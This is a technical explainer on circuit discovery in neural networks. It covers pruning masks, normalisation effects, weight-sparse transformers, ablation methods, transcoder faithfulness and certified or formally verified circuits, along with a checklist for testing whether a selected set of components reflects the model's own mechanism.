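Each added prompt is another condition that a subset of components must meet. If one subset in ten is good enough on any given prompt, independently of the other prompts, then a million subsets are enough to expect one that is good enough on about six prompts at once. A model with 1,000 components has about 10^301 subsets, which raises the number of prompts to about 300. Chen and colleagues used similar counting to argue that two circuits can match each other, but the argument applies to any target, including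 one unrelated to the model's behaviour.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which masks gave good performance on vision tasks even though the network's weights were random. Choosing which parts to keep was enough, without training the weights. A reader objected that this was only the lottery ticket hypothesis, which claims that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well, but those subnetworks still have to be trained.

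The same reader argued that finding a usable screw in a heap of random metal doesn't show that a screw's shape is uninformative about its purpose. That is fair, since a trained network does contain structure, and a mask may well find it. The random-network results show only that good performance under a mask isn't enough evidence that the structure was there.

### Normalisation

Rescaling gives a small circuit another way to reach the right answer. The final matrix is applied to a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Suppose the part of the stream that favours the right answer has size 5 and is at right angles to other content of size 50. The total length is √(5² + 50²), or about 50.2, so that part's share after rescaling is 5/50.2, or about 0.10.

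Suppose pruning leaves a signal of 0.5 beside other content of size 2. The total length is √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.06, and the signal's share is 0.5/2.06, or about 0.24. The circuit writes only a tenth of the original signal, but the final matrix receives a signal 2.4 times as strong as in the full model. Many other components may have written the remaining nine tenths in the full model, and the search can drop them all.

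Researchers can prevent this by freezing the normalisation. They run the full model first, store the number by which each normalisation step divides the stream, and use the stored numbers when they run the circuit. The pruned signal is then 0.5/50.2, or about 0.01, which is a tenth of the full model's value, as it should be.

Normalisation also lets soft gates lower the penalty without selecting anything. Suppose the replacement value is zero, and multiply the embedding and every gate by the same factor c. The stream that enters the first layer is c times its old value, and rescaling removes the factor:

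norm(c × h) = norm(h)

The first layer's components therefore receive the same inputs and compute the same outputs as before. Their gates multiply those outputs by c, so the stream leaving the layer is again c times its old value. The same holds at every layer, and after the last rescaling the logits match the original model's. With c = 0.1, the sum of the gates on GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs falls from 156 to 15.6, and a cut-off of 0.5 would delete every component, although each still computes what it did before.

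The match is exact only if the search can also shrink the embedding and the tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero is negligible. If the embedding has no gate, shrinking all the components together still barely changes their normalised inputs, provided their outputs remain much larger than the embedding. Gates that are strictly on or off prevent this trick. Average or partner-prompt replacements also prevent it, because the replacement's share of the output grows as the gate closes. Freezing the normalisation prevents it too, because the logits then shrink along with the gates.

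### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make small circuits more trustworthy by changing the model itself. They trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, so there is less room to spread one concept over many neurons.

Most of their models had eight layers and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the program set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, the share of weights it kept fell from all of them to a target, which was about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This method fixes the number of non-zero weights directly and needs no penalty. The program also let only about a quarter of activations be non-zero at each point. The team tried a version of the hard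 concrete gate from Louizos and colleagues, but it gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

They then looked for circuits in 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their components, called nodes, are much smaller than heads. A node is one neuron, one channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

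Each node has a mask parameter between −1 and 1, and the node is on when the parameter is positive. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, much as a straight-through gradient does. The loss is

task cross-entropy + k_coef × (number of nodes kept)

This is an L0 penalty, so shrinkage can't explain the problems that Drori later found with this kind of pruning. The penalty coefficient, k_coef, starts near 0.0001, and a tuning program adjusts it and seven other settings over 256 pruning runs for each model and task.

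Switched-off nodes output their average over the training data. After fitting, the program looks for the number of nodes at which the circuit's loss is exactly 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer for a typical prompt. It also fits a scale and a shift to the circuit's logits, because the probabilities are often badly calibrated once the mask is final. The scale and shift give the circuit help that the original model didn't need, and Gao and colleagues say they don't know whether this step is principled in general.

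Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. The circuits also passed a necessity test, since switching off a circuit's nodes in the full model severely damaged performance.

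The best evidence comes from a task in which the model must close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested, with two. Gao and colleagues concluded that one head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and that a second head turns the average into a decision. If so, stray open brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close with only one. The unpruned model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists.

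These predictions concern the full model on inputs outside the original task, so a circuit that worked only under its own mask would be unlikely to get them right, but they cover only one circuit. Gao and colleagues analysed circuits by hand for three tasks, chosen because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. For the bracket circuit, they also removed redundant nodes and rescaled two others to compensate. They warn that rescaling nodes freely could hide their other functions.

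Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with averages has limits. A stricter test, taken from Chan and colleagues' causal scrubbing method, replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs. This test was much harder to pass in early experiments. Gao and colleagues still argue that averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into an unnatural state should harm performance far more often than it helps. That is plausible for a mask chosen without using the loss, but a search guided by the loss can find the rare masks for which the unnatural state helps.

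### Drori's replication

Drori repeated the work on four smaller models, then compared what the circuits compute with what the full models compute. Each model had two layers and was trained on a collection of simple stories. One was dense, and the other three kept 1 in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 of their weights, respectively.

The first of the three tasks is to complete a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". The second is a simplified form of IOI, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun must match the first name. The third is to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

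The main result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On punctuation, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Many of the circuits were also easy to interpret. Drori's pruning closely followed the original, with one important change. Switched-off nodes output zero instead of their average, because zeros usually gave much smaller circuits. A researcher with experience of similar experiments reported in a comment on the post that averages had generally given smaller circuits in those experiments.

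#### A nonsense task

Drori changed the answers to the first task to test whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. The right word became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, which gives sentences like "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit of about 30 nodes got the loss below 0.05, which means it typically gave the required word a probability of at least 95% over the whole vocabulary. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

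The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, so circuit size carries some information. But 30 nodes is still very few, and someone who saw only the circuit's size and loss might conclude that the model had learned the rule. The task wasn't completely foreign to the model, because the answer still depended on the name's gender, which the model already represents. The mask had to link that information to two new words. A rule based on a distinction that the model doesn't represent might need a much larger circuit, or might be impossible to implement.

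#### Missing attention and changed roles

In one circuit for the real pronoun task, all the information passes through a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and barely to other words, so an average over the whole sentence mostly reflects the name. According to Drori, the full model could not have worked this way. The three-edge IOI circuit in GPT-2 small also has a head with no queries or keys, so the problem may not be specific to sparse models.

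Drori also compared the activations of the same nodes in the circuit and in the full model, and describes three whose roles changed:

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 (IOI) | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, node 244 (IOI) | at the last token, shows the gender of the first name | at the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
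| Layer 1 MLP output, node 1455 (punctuation) | separates questions from other sentences | doesn't separate them at the last token |

The first change may be fairly harmless. In both the circuit and the full model, the node seems to take a higher value for male names than for female ones, so a constant shift on names could account for the difference. The other two changes are more serious because their nodes carry information in the circuit that they don't carry at the same position in the full model. An explanation based on the circuit would therefore assign these nodes a role they don't have in the model.

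#### One hundred pruning runs

The simplified IOI task allowed a direct test of how circuits behave on new inputs. Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules give the right pronoun on all of these sentences, but they disagree when both names have the same gender:

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Gender of first name | Opposite gender to second name |
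|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

In this test, the full model, which kept 1 in 200 of its weights, was right 89% of the time when the two names had opposite genders and 81% when they had the same gender. It must therefore have relied mainly on the first name. The second name may also have had some influence, since accuracy was lower when the genders matched.

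Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits whose loss was below 0.15. On sentences with two names of the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, even though the full model gets most of these sentences right. The failing circuits implemented only the second rule. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that behaved quite differently on the new sentences.

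Adding names of the same gender to the prompts would have been a sensible precaution because it would have ruled out the second rule, but another shortcut might remain. Even without that change, a method that preserves the model's own mechanism should find the first rule, because the model is the same either way.

#### Freezing the normalisation

Drori suspected that the circuits were benefiting from normalisation. The residual stream just before the final normalisation was indeed smaller in the pruned model, so normalising it enlarged the remaining signal. When Drori froze the normalisation at the full model's values, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

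Larger circuits were not always better. Freezing improved performance on names of the same gender in the model that kept 1 in 200 weights, but worsened it in the smaller model that kept 1 in 64. Drori tuned the settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so the runs are not fully independent, and the settings may by chance have been better for one model than the other. Drori still considers freezing the right thing to do, but it prevents only one of the ways a circuit can go wrong. Cancellation and shortcuts in the data can still occur.

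#### How far the criticism reaches

Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training, and stresses that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* takes up that question by using an automated pipeline of language models to test whether individual weights make sense over the whole training distribution, rather than on a single task.

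The results also don't show that the circuits published by Gao and colleagues are wrong. Drori's models were much smaller, and the switch from averages to zeros may have made the circuits less faithful. Drori acknowledges this, and adds that using averages would have required around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Comparing each node's activations in the circuit and in the full model would take little compute and could show whether the published circuits have the same problems.

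It is less clear how to turn faithfulness into a single score. Drori tried measuring how much removing each node hurt the full model, then counting how many of the top 20 or so nodes were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on nearly all inputs in ways that were hard to interpret, and Drori suspects that these nodes only keep the activations in a normal range. So a low score may be weak evidence about whether the circuit has captured the task.

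### Random and adversarial ablation

In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who helped develop a method called parameter decomposition reported similar problems and attributed them to complete ablation, which switches off every unselected component at once. In a large network, the search can switch off components that matter but whose effects cancel out. The researcher proposed switching off only some of the unselected components, with a different subset each time. If the unselected components are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which of them are running.

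The four contributions of +4, −3, +1 and −1 show why this helps. If the set contains only the third component, there are eight ways to switch the other three on and off, and the total is +1 in only two of them. In the other six it ranges from −3 to +5. In general, if the unselected components contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, and each is on half of the time, the expected squared error is

¼ × (sum of the c's)² + ¼ × (sum of their squares)

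Complete ablation measures only the square of the sum, which is zero here because 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. The second term adds up the squares, so contributions of opposite sign can't cancel. The expected error is therefore ¼ × (16 + 9 + 1) = 6.5 for the set with only the third component and ¼ × (1 + 1) = 0.5 for the set with the first two.

This differs from the random gates that many mask searches use, such as the hard concrete gate. Those gates are random while the search selects components, but as the search converges, the unselected components are off in nearly every pass, so the search ends up testing complete ablation. Here, the unselected components must keep switching on and off until the search ends.

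An adversary, a program that searches for the subset with the highest loss, can replace random choice. It uses gradient ascent to adjust which unselected components are on. In the example, when only the third component is selected, the adversary can push the total to +5 or −3, an error of 4. When the selected set contains the first two components, the largest error it can cause is 1.

Suppose the loss is half the square of this worst error, plus λ per component. At λ = 0.3, the third component alone gives a loss of 8 + 0.3 = 8.3, all four give 0 + 1.2 = 1.2, and the first two give 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The search now selects the first two, which do most of the computation. Under complete ablation, it would have selected the third alone, with a loss of 0.3.

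An adversary that can choose a new subset of components for every prompt can break a good circuit too. Suppose a network has 1,000 irrelevant components, each of which changes the output by +0.01 or −0.01 at random on any prompt. The adversary can leave on only the 500 or so that push the output down, which lowers it by about 5. If it has to use the same subset for a batch of 64 prompts, most of the noise averages out, and it can shift the average output by only about 0.5. The comment therefore recommends this restriction. It also argues that the method removes the need to freeze the normalisation, which makes sense because a circuit can't depend on an unusually small residual stream if other components may switch back on at any time.

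The comment doesn't report a trial on weight-sparse transformers, so the size of their circuits under this test is unknown. The circuits would probably grow, because leaving out any component that affects the output, including one that makes the right answer less likely, would count as error.

#### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to a model's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the first version and tested it on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

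The method doesn't assume that heads or neurons are the right units. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A matrix can have more terms than rows or columns, and in attention layers a single term often spans several heads. Training adjusts the terms so that together they reproduce the model's weights, while as few as possible matter for any one input.

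Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if, on each input, every subset that contains the important terms gives the model's output. If 20 of 1,000 terms are important for a prompt, the other 980 have 2⁹⁸⁰ subsets, without counting those in which terms are only partly on, so no program can test them all. The previous version of the method sampled subsets at random. Bushnaq and colleagues use an adversary to look for the most damaging subsets, and point out that no application of the random version had measured whether the decomposition still gives the model's output on those.

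This requirement also makes it easier to combine explanations. Suppose the third component, which contributes +1, passes as the circuit for one task, and the circuit for another task includes the first component, which contributes +4. Running both circuits together changes the first task's total from +1 to +5. If each circuit had passed the test with any of the other components on, adding the second circuit would have made no difference.

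Bushnaq and colleagues report that their method needs fewer active parts for a given accuracy than transcoders, a common alternative, under standard training objectives. They also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing a few of its weights by hand, which tests whether the parts do what the researchers think. These results come from one small model. Bushnaq and colleagues add that calling the parts the network's true mechanisms assumes that a real network has such mechanisms.

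### The same incentive in transcoders

Drori expects attribution graphs, another kind of circuit diagram, to be more faithful than pruned circuits, because the method that produces them doesn't directly minimise the task loss. But many of these graphs depend on transcoders, which are small networks that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. Transcoders have their own sparsity penalty, and they can predict the output correctly by different steps from those the MLP takes.

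Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case. The original model takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Most of the training inputs are random, but one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appears repeatedly. A transcoder that works like the model needs three active features for this input, one for each 1. With a penalty on active features, the transcoder instead learned a single feature that detects the whole input and produces the whole answer. The original model has no such feature. The feature became more pronounced as the repeated input became more common and as the penalty grew stronger.

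In this toy model, Olah nearly eliminated the problem by training the transcoder to match the MLP's slopes as well as its outputs. In the original model, a small change in the first number affects only the first output. With the special feature, it affects the first three, so the slopes differ even when the outputs agree. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and suggests that matching the slopes perfectly may not be desirable in real models, where one neuron can help represent several features.

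Cross-layer transcoders, which *Circuit Tracing* (2025) used to study language models at Anthropic, can also produce circuits that do not work as the model does. Each feature can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. When researchers study one prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns and normalisation values and add corrections for the remaining errors. Barez and colleagues explain that this makes the outputs match the model's exactly on that prompt. Because the method guarantees this match, it isn't evidence that the features follow the model's steps. When the transcoder's outputs fully replace the model's activations, the most likely next token stays the same on only about half of a sample of text.

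Suppose the original model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A faithful transcoder needs two active features, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature that reads A and writes both B and C. This halves a penalty that counts active features. Another common penalty joins everything a feature writes into one long vector and multiplies that vector's length by the feature's strength. If every strength is 1 and the vectors written for B and C each have length 1, the penalty is 2 for the two features and √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, for the single feature.

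*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example in a toy model with a known circuit. The model takes four inputs and outputs yes if exactly one of the first two is on and exactly one of the last two is on. Its first layer computes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. With a strong enough penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output but had no active features in the second layer, even though the toy model's answer depends on that layer. Instead, the transcoder's first-layer features detected the four input combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the final answer directly. A transcoder that could write only to its own layer recovered both steps.

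The evidence from real language models is weaker. For a phrase from a standard software licence, the two kinds of transcoder gave conflicting accounts of how Gemma-2-2B predicts the next word. The per-layer version pointed to general features for lists of verbs plus some memorisation, while the cross-layer version pointed to memorisation alone. Nobody knows the true circuit, so either account could be right.

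Penalizing a feature separately for what it writes at each layer would remove the single feature's advantage under the second kind of penalty, because its penalty would then also be 2. The faithful pair's penalty would still be no lower than the shortcut's, so minimizing the penalty would not favor the pair.

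## Checking a selected set before reporting it

A set of components can match a model's outputs and beat random sets while working differently from the model. No single test rules this out, so a researcher needs several, each supporting a different claim. The table lists nine checks in a sensible order. The early ones establish that the set is well defined and repeatable, and the last two concern the mechanism. A "run" is one pass of the test prompts through the model, and a "fit" is one repeat of the whole gate search.

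| Check | Claim it tests | Cost | Failing result | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test with binary gates | The components do the task without their fitted gate values | 1 run on new prompts | Score too low, or well above the model's | Other sets may do as well |
| Repeat over seeds and resampled prompts | The search finds the same components each time | 10–30 fits | Fits share few components | The search may repeat the same mistake |
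| Vary λ and reverse the penalty | The task, not the penalty, decides which gates close | 3–6 fits | "Idle" components open at a lower λ | Redundant components still look idle |
| Compare with random sets of equal size from the same layers | The choice of components matters | 1 run per random set | Many random sets score as well | A search can beat random sets even on a task the model never learned |
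| Remove the set and test what remains | The model needs the set | 1 run, plus 1 per random set | No more damage than random removal | Other tasks may need the set too |
| Search again with the set forbidden | No other set will do | 1 fit or a λ sweep | Another set passes | The search may have missed one |
| Try a nonsense task | A small set is hard to find by accident | A λ sweep | An equally small set passes | The set may still use a shortcut |
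| Test on prompts where rival mechanisms disagree | The set follows the model's rule | New prompts, 2 runs | Set and model give different answers | There may be rules nobody considered |
| Compare activations in the pruned and full model | The parts do the same thing in isolation | 2 runs | A component responds to different things | Later parts may use its output differently |

### An invented example: 12 heads out of 144

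The numbers in this example are invented. A model the size of GPT-2 small has 98% accuracy and an average logit difference of 3.0 on the IOI task. A researcher gives each of its 144 attention heads an L1-penalised gate, leaves the MLPs running and uses average outputs as replacement values. At λ = 0.02, 12 gates end above the cut-off of 0.5. The researcher decided in advance that the selected set's average logit difference must be within 15% of the full model's.

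With the fitted gates, the logit difference is 2.9. With the 12 selected gates set to 1 and the others to 0, it is 2.7 on new prompts, or 90% of the full model's, so the set passes. Replacing all 144 heads gives 0.1, which shows that the MLPs alone don't account for most of the 2.7.

Pairs of fits that differ only in their seed share 11 of 12 heads on average across ten fits, a Jaccard overlap of 0.85. Pairs from twenty fits on resampled prompts share only eight on average, an overlap of 0.5. Two random sets of k components out of n overlap by about k/(2n − k), which is 0.04 here, so the selection is far from random but depends on the prompts. Seven heads appear in all 20 fits, and the other five vary among a group of 25. The seven alone give a logit difference of only 1.6, so additional heads are needed, but several different heads from the group can serve.

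A selected set that is stable across prompts may still change with the search settings. In Mahale's grid of IOI searches, 73.2% of pairs had conflicting statements. Comparing only searches with the same sample of prompts barely changed that share (73.1%), while comparing only those with the same evaluation score lowered it to 59.4%.

When the researcher cuts λ to a fifth of its original value, the search keeps 27 heads, including 10 of the original 12. Many heads outside the original set therefore help a little. When the researcher reverses the penalty, 6 of the 132 unselected heads stay closed, which suggests that they work against the right answer. The other 126 open, but they include heads that help only a little and perhaps redundant ones.

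The researcher then draws 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The best one reaches a logit difference of 0.9. If the selected set were another random draw, the chance of it beating all 1,000 would be 1 in 1,001. With only five random sets, that chance would be 1 in 6, which is too high to support any claim.

Random sets also need to match the selected set in size. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, statements based on the selected circuits disagreed 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits, which made the search look worse than chance. At equal sizes, statements based on random circuits disagreed more often. Pooling had made random selection look stable because random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touched every component and so all produced the same statement.

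Removing the 12 heads from the full model lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.2, so necessity is 1 − 1.2/3.0 = 60%. Removing the most damaging random set lowers the logit difference only to 2.4. Removing the 12 heads raises perplexity on ordinary text by 5%, compared with 4% for 12 random heads, so most of the extra damage is specific to IOI.

With the 12 gates held at zero, a new search finds 19 other heads that reach a logit difference of 2.6 by themselves, so the original set is not the only one that passes. However, the full model without the original 12 reached only 1.2 even with these 19 heads running, so they don't make up for the loss. Removing the 19 instead leaves the logit difference at 2.7, so the full model hardly depends on them.

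The nonsense task uses the same prompts, but the required answer is "green" when the correct name comes first in the sentence and "seven" when it comes second. With 12 heads, accuracy is 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reaching 96% takes 45 heads. The small size of the original set is therefore some evidence that it uses structure the model learned for IOI.

The next check is to test the selected set on prompts where rival explanations predict different answers. A model could solve ordinary IOI sentences by choosing the name that isn't the giver's, or by choosing the name that occurs least often. These rules give different answers for "When Mary and John went to the store, John laughed and John waved. Mary gave a drink to". The giver is Mary, so the first rule gives John. Mary occurs twice and John three times, so the second gives Mary. On such prompts, the full model chooses the name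 that isn't the giver's 86% of the time, but the 12-head set does so only 31%. The set must be relying largely on something else, probably on counting names.

To find out why, the researcher records how much each head adds to the logit difference on every prompt, in the full model and in the pruned one. The correlation between the two sets of values is above 0.9 for nine heads and below 0.3 for the other three. One of these three attends to the repeated name in the full model but spreads its attention evenly in the pruned one, because the search removed earlier heads that its attention pattern depended on. It may therefore be counting names, as the three-edge IOI circuit probably does.

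The researcher can report that these 12 heads are enough for the model to choose the right name on ordinary IOI sentences when the MLPs are running and the other heads are fixed at their averages. The researcher can also report that removing the 12 heads damages the model far more than removing random heads from the same layers. The results don't support the claim that the 12 heads are the mechanism the model uses for IOI. A reasonable next step would be to add the missing earlier heads and repeat the last two checks.

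### Why the thresholds are conventions

The 15% tolerance in the example is arbitrary, and so are many published cut-offs. Cavus and colleagues flag a selection if fits on bootstrap samples overlap by less than 0.7 on average, if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a close partner outside the set, or if less than half of the set ranks at the top under an L2 penalty. They don't derive these numbers from an error rate or from tests on models with a known answer.

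Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.7 share about 82% of their members. Sets of 12 must share at least ten members to pass, since ten gives an overlap of 0.71 and nine gives 0.60. Sets of four must be identical, because sharing three members gives only 0.6. The result also depends on how the researcher resamples. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original examples at least once, while a random half contains 50%, so the same search would probably produce lower overlaps on random halves.

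The overlap between resamples is more informative when reported alongside the overlap for random sets and for different seeds on the same prompts. In the 12-head example, it is 0.5, compared with 0.04 for random sets and 0.85 for different seeds, so a reader can see that the choice of prompts causes most of the variation.

### A guarantee against changes to the examples

A penalty doesn't guarantee that a search would select the same components if a few examples changed. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers such a guarantee for any search algorithm. Its program deletes each example with probability d, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if, with 99.9% confidence, the search selects it in more than a share τ of such runs. The program rules a component out if the search omits it equally consistently. Otherwise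 it abstains, which also leaves the component out. The procedure resembles stability selection, which instead limits the expected number of false selections.

To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose someone changes r of the examples. With probability dʳ, the random deletions remove every changed example, and the search sees the same data as before. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − dʳ. A share above τ stays above one half if τ − (1 − dʳ) is at least ½, which means

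r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log d

rounded down to a whole number. The changes can be insertions, deletions or replacements. For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. For GPT-2 small, they used d = 0.95 or 0.99, and r ranged from 8 to 59.

The theorem states that the method would make the same decision about a certified component after the change, but the proof shows only that most runs would still select it. With d = 0.6, for example, changing one image could lower a component's share of runs from 0.96 to 0.56. Most runs would still select the component, but it would not be certified if certification were repeated, because its share would be below 0.95.

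Large values of r also require deleting nearly all the data. The GPT-2 circuits came from 100 prompts per task, so d = 0.99 leaves an average of one prompt per run, and none in about 37% of runs. A search whose result didn't depend on the prompts would be perfectly stable, so a large r doesn't show that a circuit is right.

On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits in ResNet-101 reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the channels, while ordinary circuits peaked at 83% with 70% of the channels. The full model reached 78%. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit can gain accuracy by favouring the answer "crocodile". On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers usually get wrong, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%. These circuits may be useful for finding features of a class, but they don't reproduce the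 model's behaviour. In a vision transformer, the best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

In GPT-2 small, certified circuits and ordinary EAP-IG circuits both reached 100% accuracy on IOI, a harder version of IOI and the task with years. The certified circuits used 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on the harder version and 75% fewer on the task with years. Anani and colleagues chose the best of nine combinations of d and τ for each result, which gave the certified circuits an advantage.

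For ResNet-101, one ordinary search took about 1 second and 1,000 separate searches took 1,007 seconds. Storing and reusing each image's scores reduced the total to 2.4 seconds. This works for methods that score each example separately, but a gate search fits all the gates jointly and must be rerun for each sample. If one fit takes five minutes, 1,000 fits take about three and a half days. Fewer fits can be enough, since Anani and colleagues calculate that 53 to 154 unanimous runs suffice for τ from 0.7 to 0.9.

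The method judges each component separately, so it doesn't guarantee that the resulting circuit does the task. In the 12-head example, it would probably certify the seven stable heads and abstain on the heads that compete for the other five places. The seven heads alone would fail to meet the researcher's tolerance.

### A guarantee over continuous ranges

A circuit can agree with the model on every tested input and disagree on others. Suppose a model computes max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) and a circuit keeps only the first term. The two agree exactly at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, but they differ by more than a tolerance of 0.1 for any x above 1.1. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verification software to prove that no such failure exists anywhere in a chosen range of inputs.

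One method joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then calculates bounds on the difference between the two outputs over a whole range of inputs. The search starts with the full network and tries to delete one component at a time, keeping a deletion only if the verifier can prove that the difference stays within the tolerance. To cover a range of replacement values for the unselected components, a similar construction gives the full network a separate input and lets those components take any values they have there as that input varies over a range.

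The table compares this search with one that checks the same tolerance only on sampled inputs. Sizes are average counts of neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. The last column gives the share of circuits from the sampled search that stay within the tolerance over the whole range. This share is 100% by construction for the proven search.

| Dataset | Time, sampled | Time, proven | Size, sampled | Size, proven | Sampled circuits that hold |
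|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The guarantee adds at most about three components on average but makes the search thousands of times slower. Changing the replacement values caused similar failures. On MNIST, only 58.0% of circuits found using zeros as replacement values, and 55.7% of those found using averages, stayed within the tolerance over the full range of replacement values. Circuits proven to stay within the tolerance were slightly smaller than either, averaging 17 neurons, and took 715 seconds to find.

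Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". Suppose three components contribute +1, +4 and −4 to the logit difference, and a selected set must match their total of +1. Removing any one component changes the total, but removing the second and third together leaves it at +1. A set can therefore contain a removable group even when no single component can be removed.

This can't happen if the test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a passing set never makes it fail. Suppose a search tries removing each component once, and the final set still contains a removable group. The set passes without the group, so by monotonicity any larger set that lacks just one member of the group passes too. The search would therefore have removed that member when it tried. Ordinary output tests are not monotone, as the +4 and −4 show. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined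 test is monotone if the range of replacement values covers the input range and any mixture of values in it is also allowed. An unselected component may then already take its normal value, so adding it to the set can't cause a new failure.

Monotone tests also give a lower bound on circuit size. If removing a group of components from the full network makes it fail the test, every passing circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The smallest set with a member from every such group is therefore no larger than the smallest passing circuit. If that set also passes the test, no passing circuit is smaller. Hadad and colleagues listed groups of up to three components, which for 144 heads would mean testing 497,784 groups.

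All these experiments used small vision networks, because verifiers can't yet handle large modern models. The ranges cover small changes to pixel values, which have no direct equivalent in text because text changes by replacing one word with another. The proofs also cover only outputs, so a proven circuit could still produce them through different internal steps than the full model's.

### A guarantee that no single component can go

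Checking every deletion with an ordinary output test is practical for language models. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to Qwen3-1.7B, with 476 heads and MLPs, and Qwen3-8B, with 1,188. They measure the KL divergence from the full model with values from another prompt in place of the unselected components. A set passes if

KL with only the set running ≤ 0.2 × KL with everything replaced

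The pruning program tries deleting components in the order of their EAP scores and keeps a deletion only if the remaining set passes the test. The final set passes, and removing any single component from it would make it fail. All 92 pruned circuits in an audit met this condition.

One pruning pass over Qwen3-1.7B takes 476 tests, each on 12 questions. Confirming that a finished 55-component circuit is minimal takes another 55 tests. The paper's main method instead trains a small network to propose many sets, rewarding each passing set that doesn't duplicate or contain another. Training took 4,800 tests for ten MMLU subjects, about as many as one pruning pass per subject, and the trained network found an average of nine minimal circuits per subject. Tsui and colleagues also tried hard concrete gates, but those masks failed the test when cut to the size of the smallest of these circuits.

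The test is far from monotone. Adding random components to circuits that had passed made 83% of them fail in Qwen3-1.7B and 56% in Qwen3-8B. A group of components might therefore be removable even when no single component is. The failures also suggest that many circuits work only while most other components are off, which is the weakness that random and adversarial ablation are meant to expose. A 12-head set has only 4,095 smaller subsets, including the empty one, so testing them all can rule out removable groups directly.

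A passing circuit is guaranteed to close at least 80% of the gap in KL divergence between replacing every component and running the full model, but only on the questions used in the search. On new questions from the same subjects, the circuits that the trained network found closed only 38% of the gap. They chose the right answer 21% of the time, compared with 64% for the full model and 25% for guessing.
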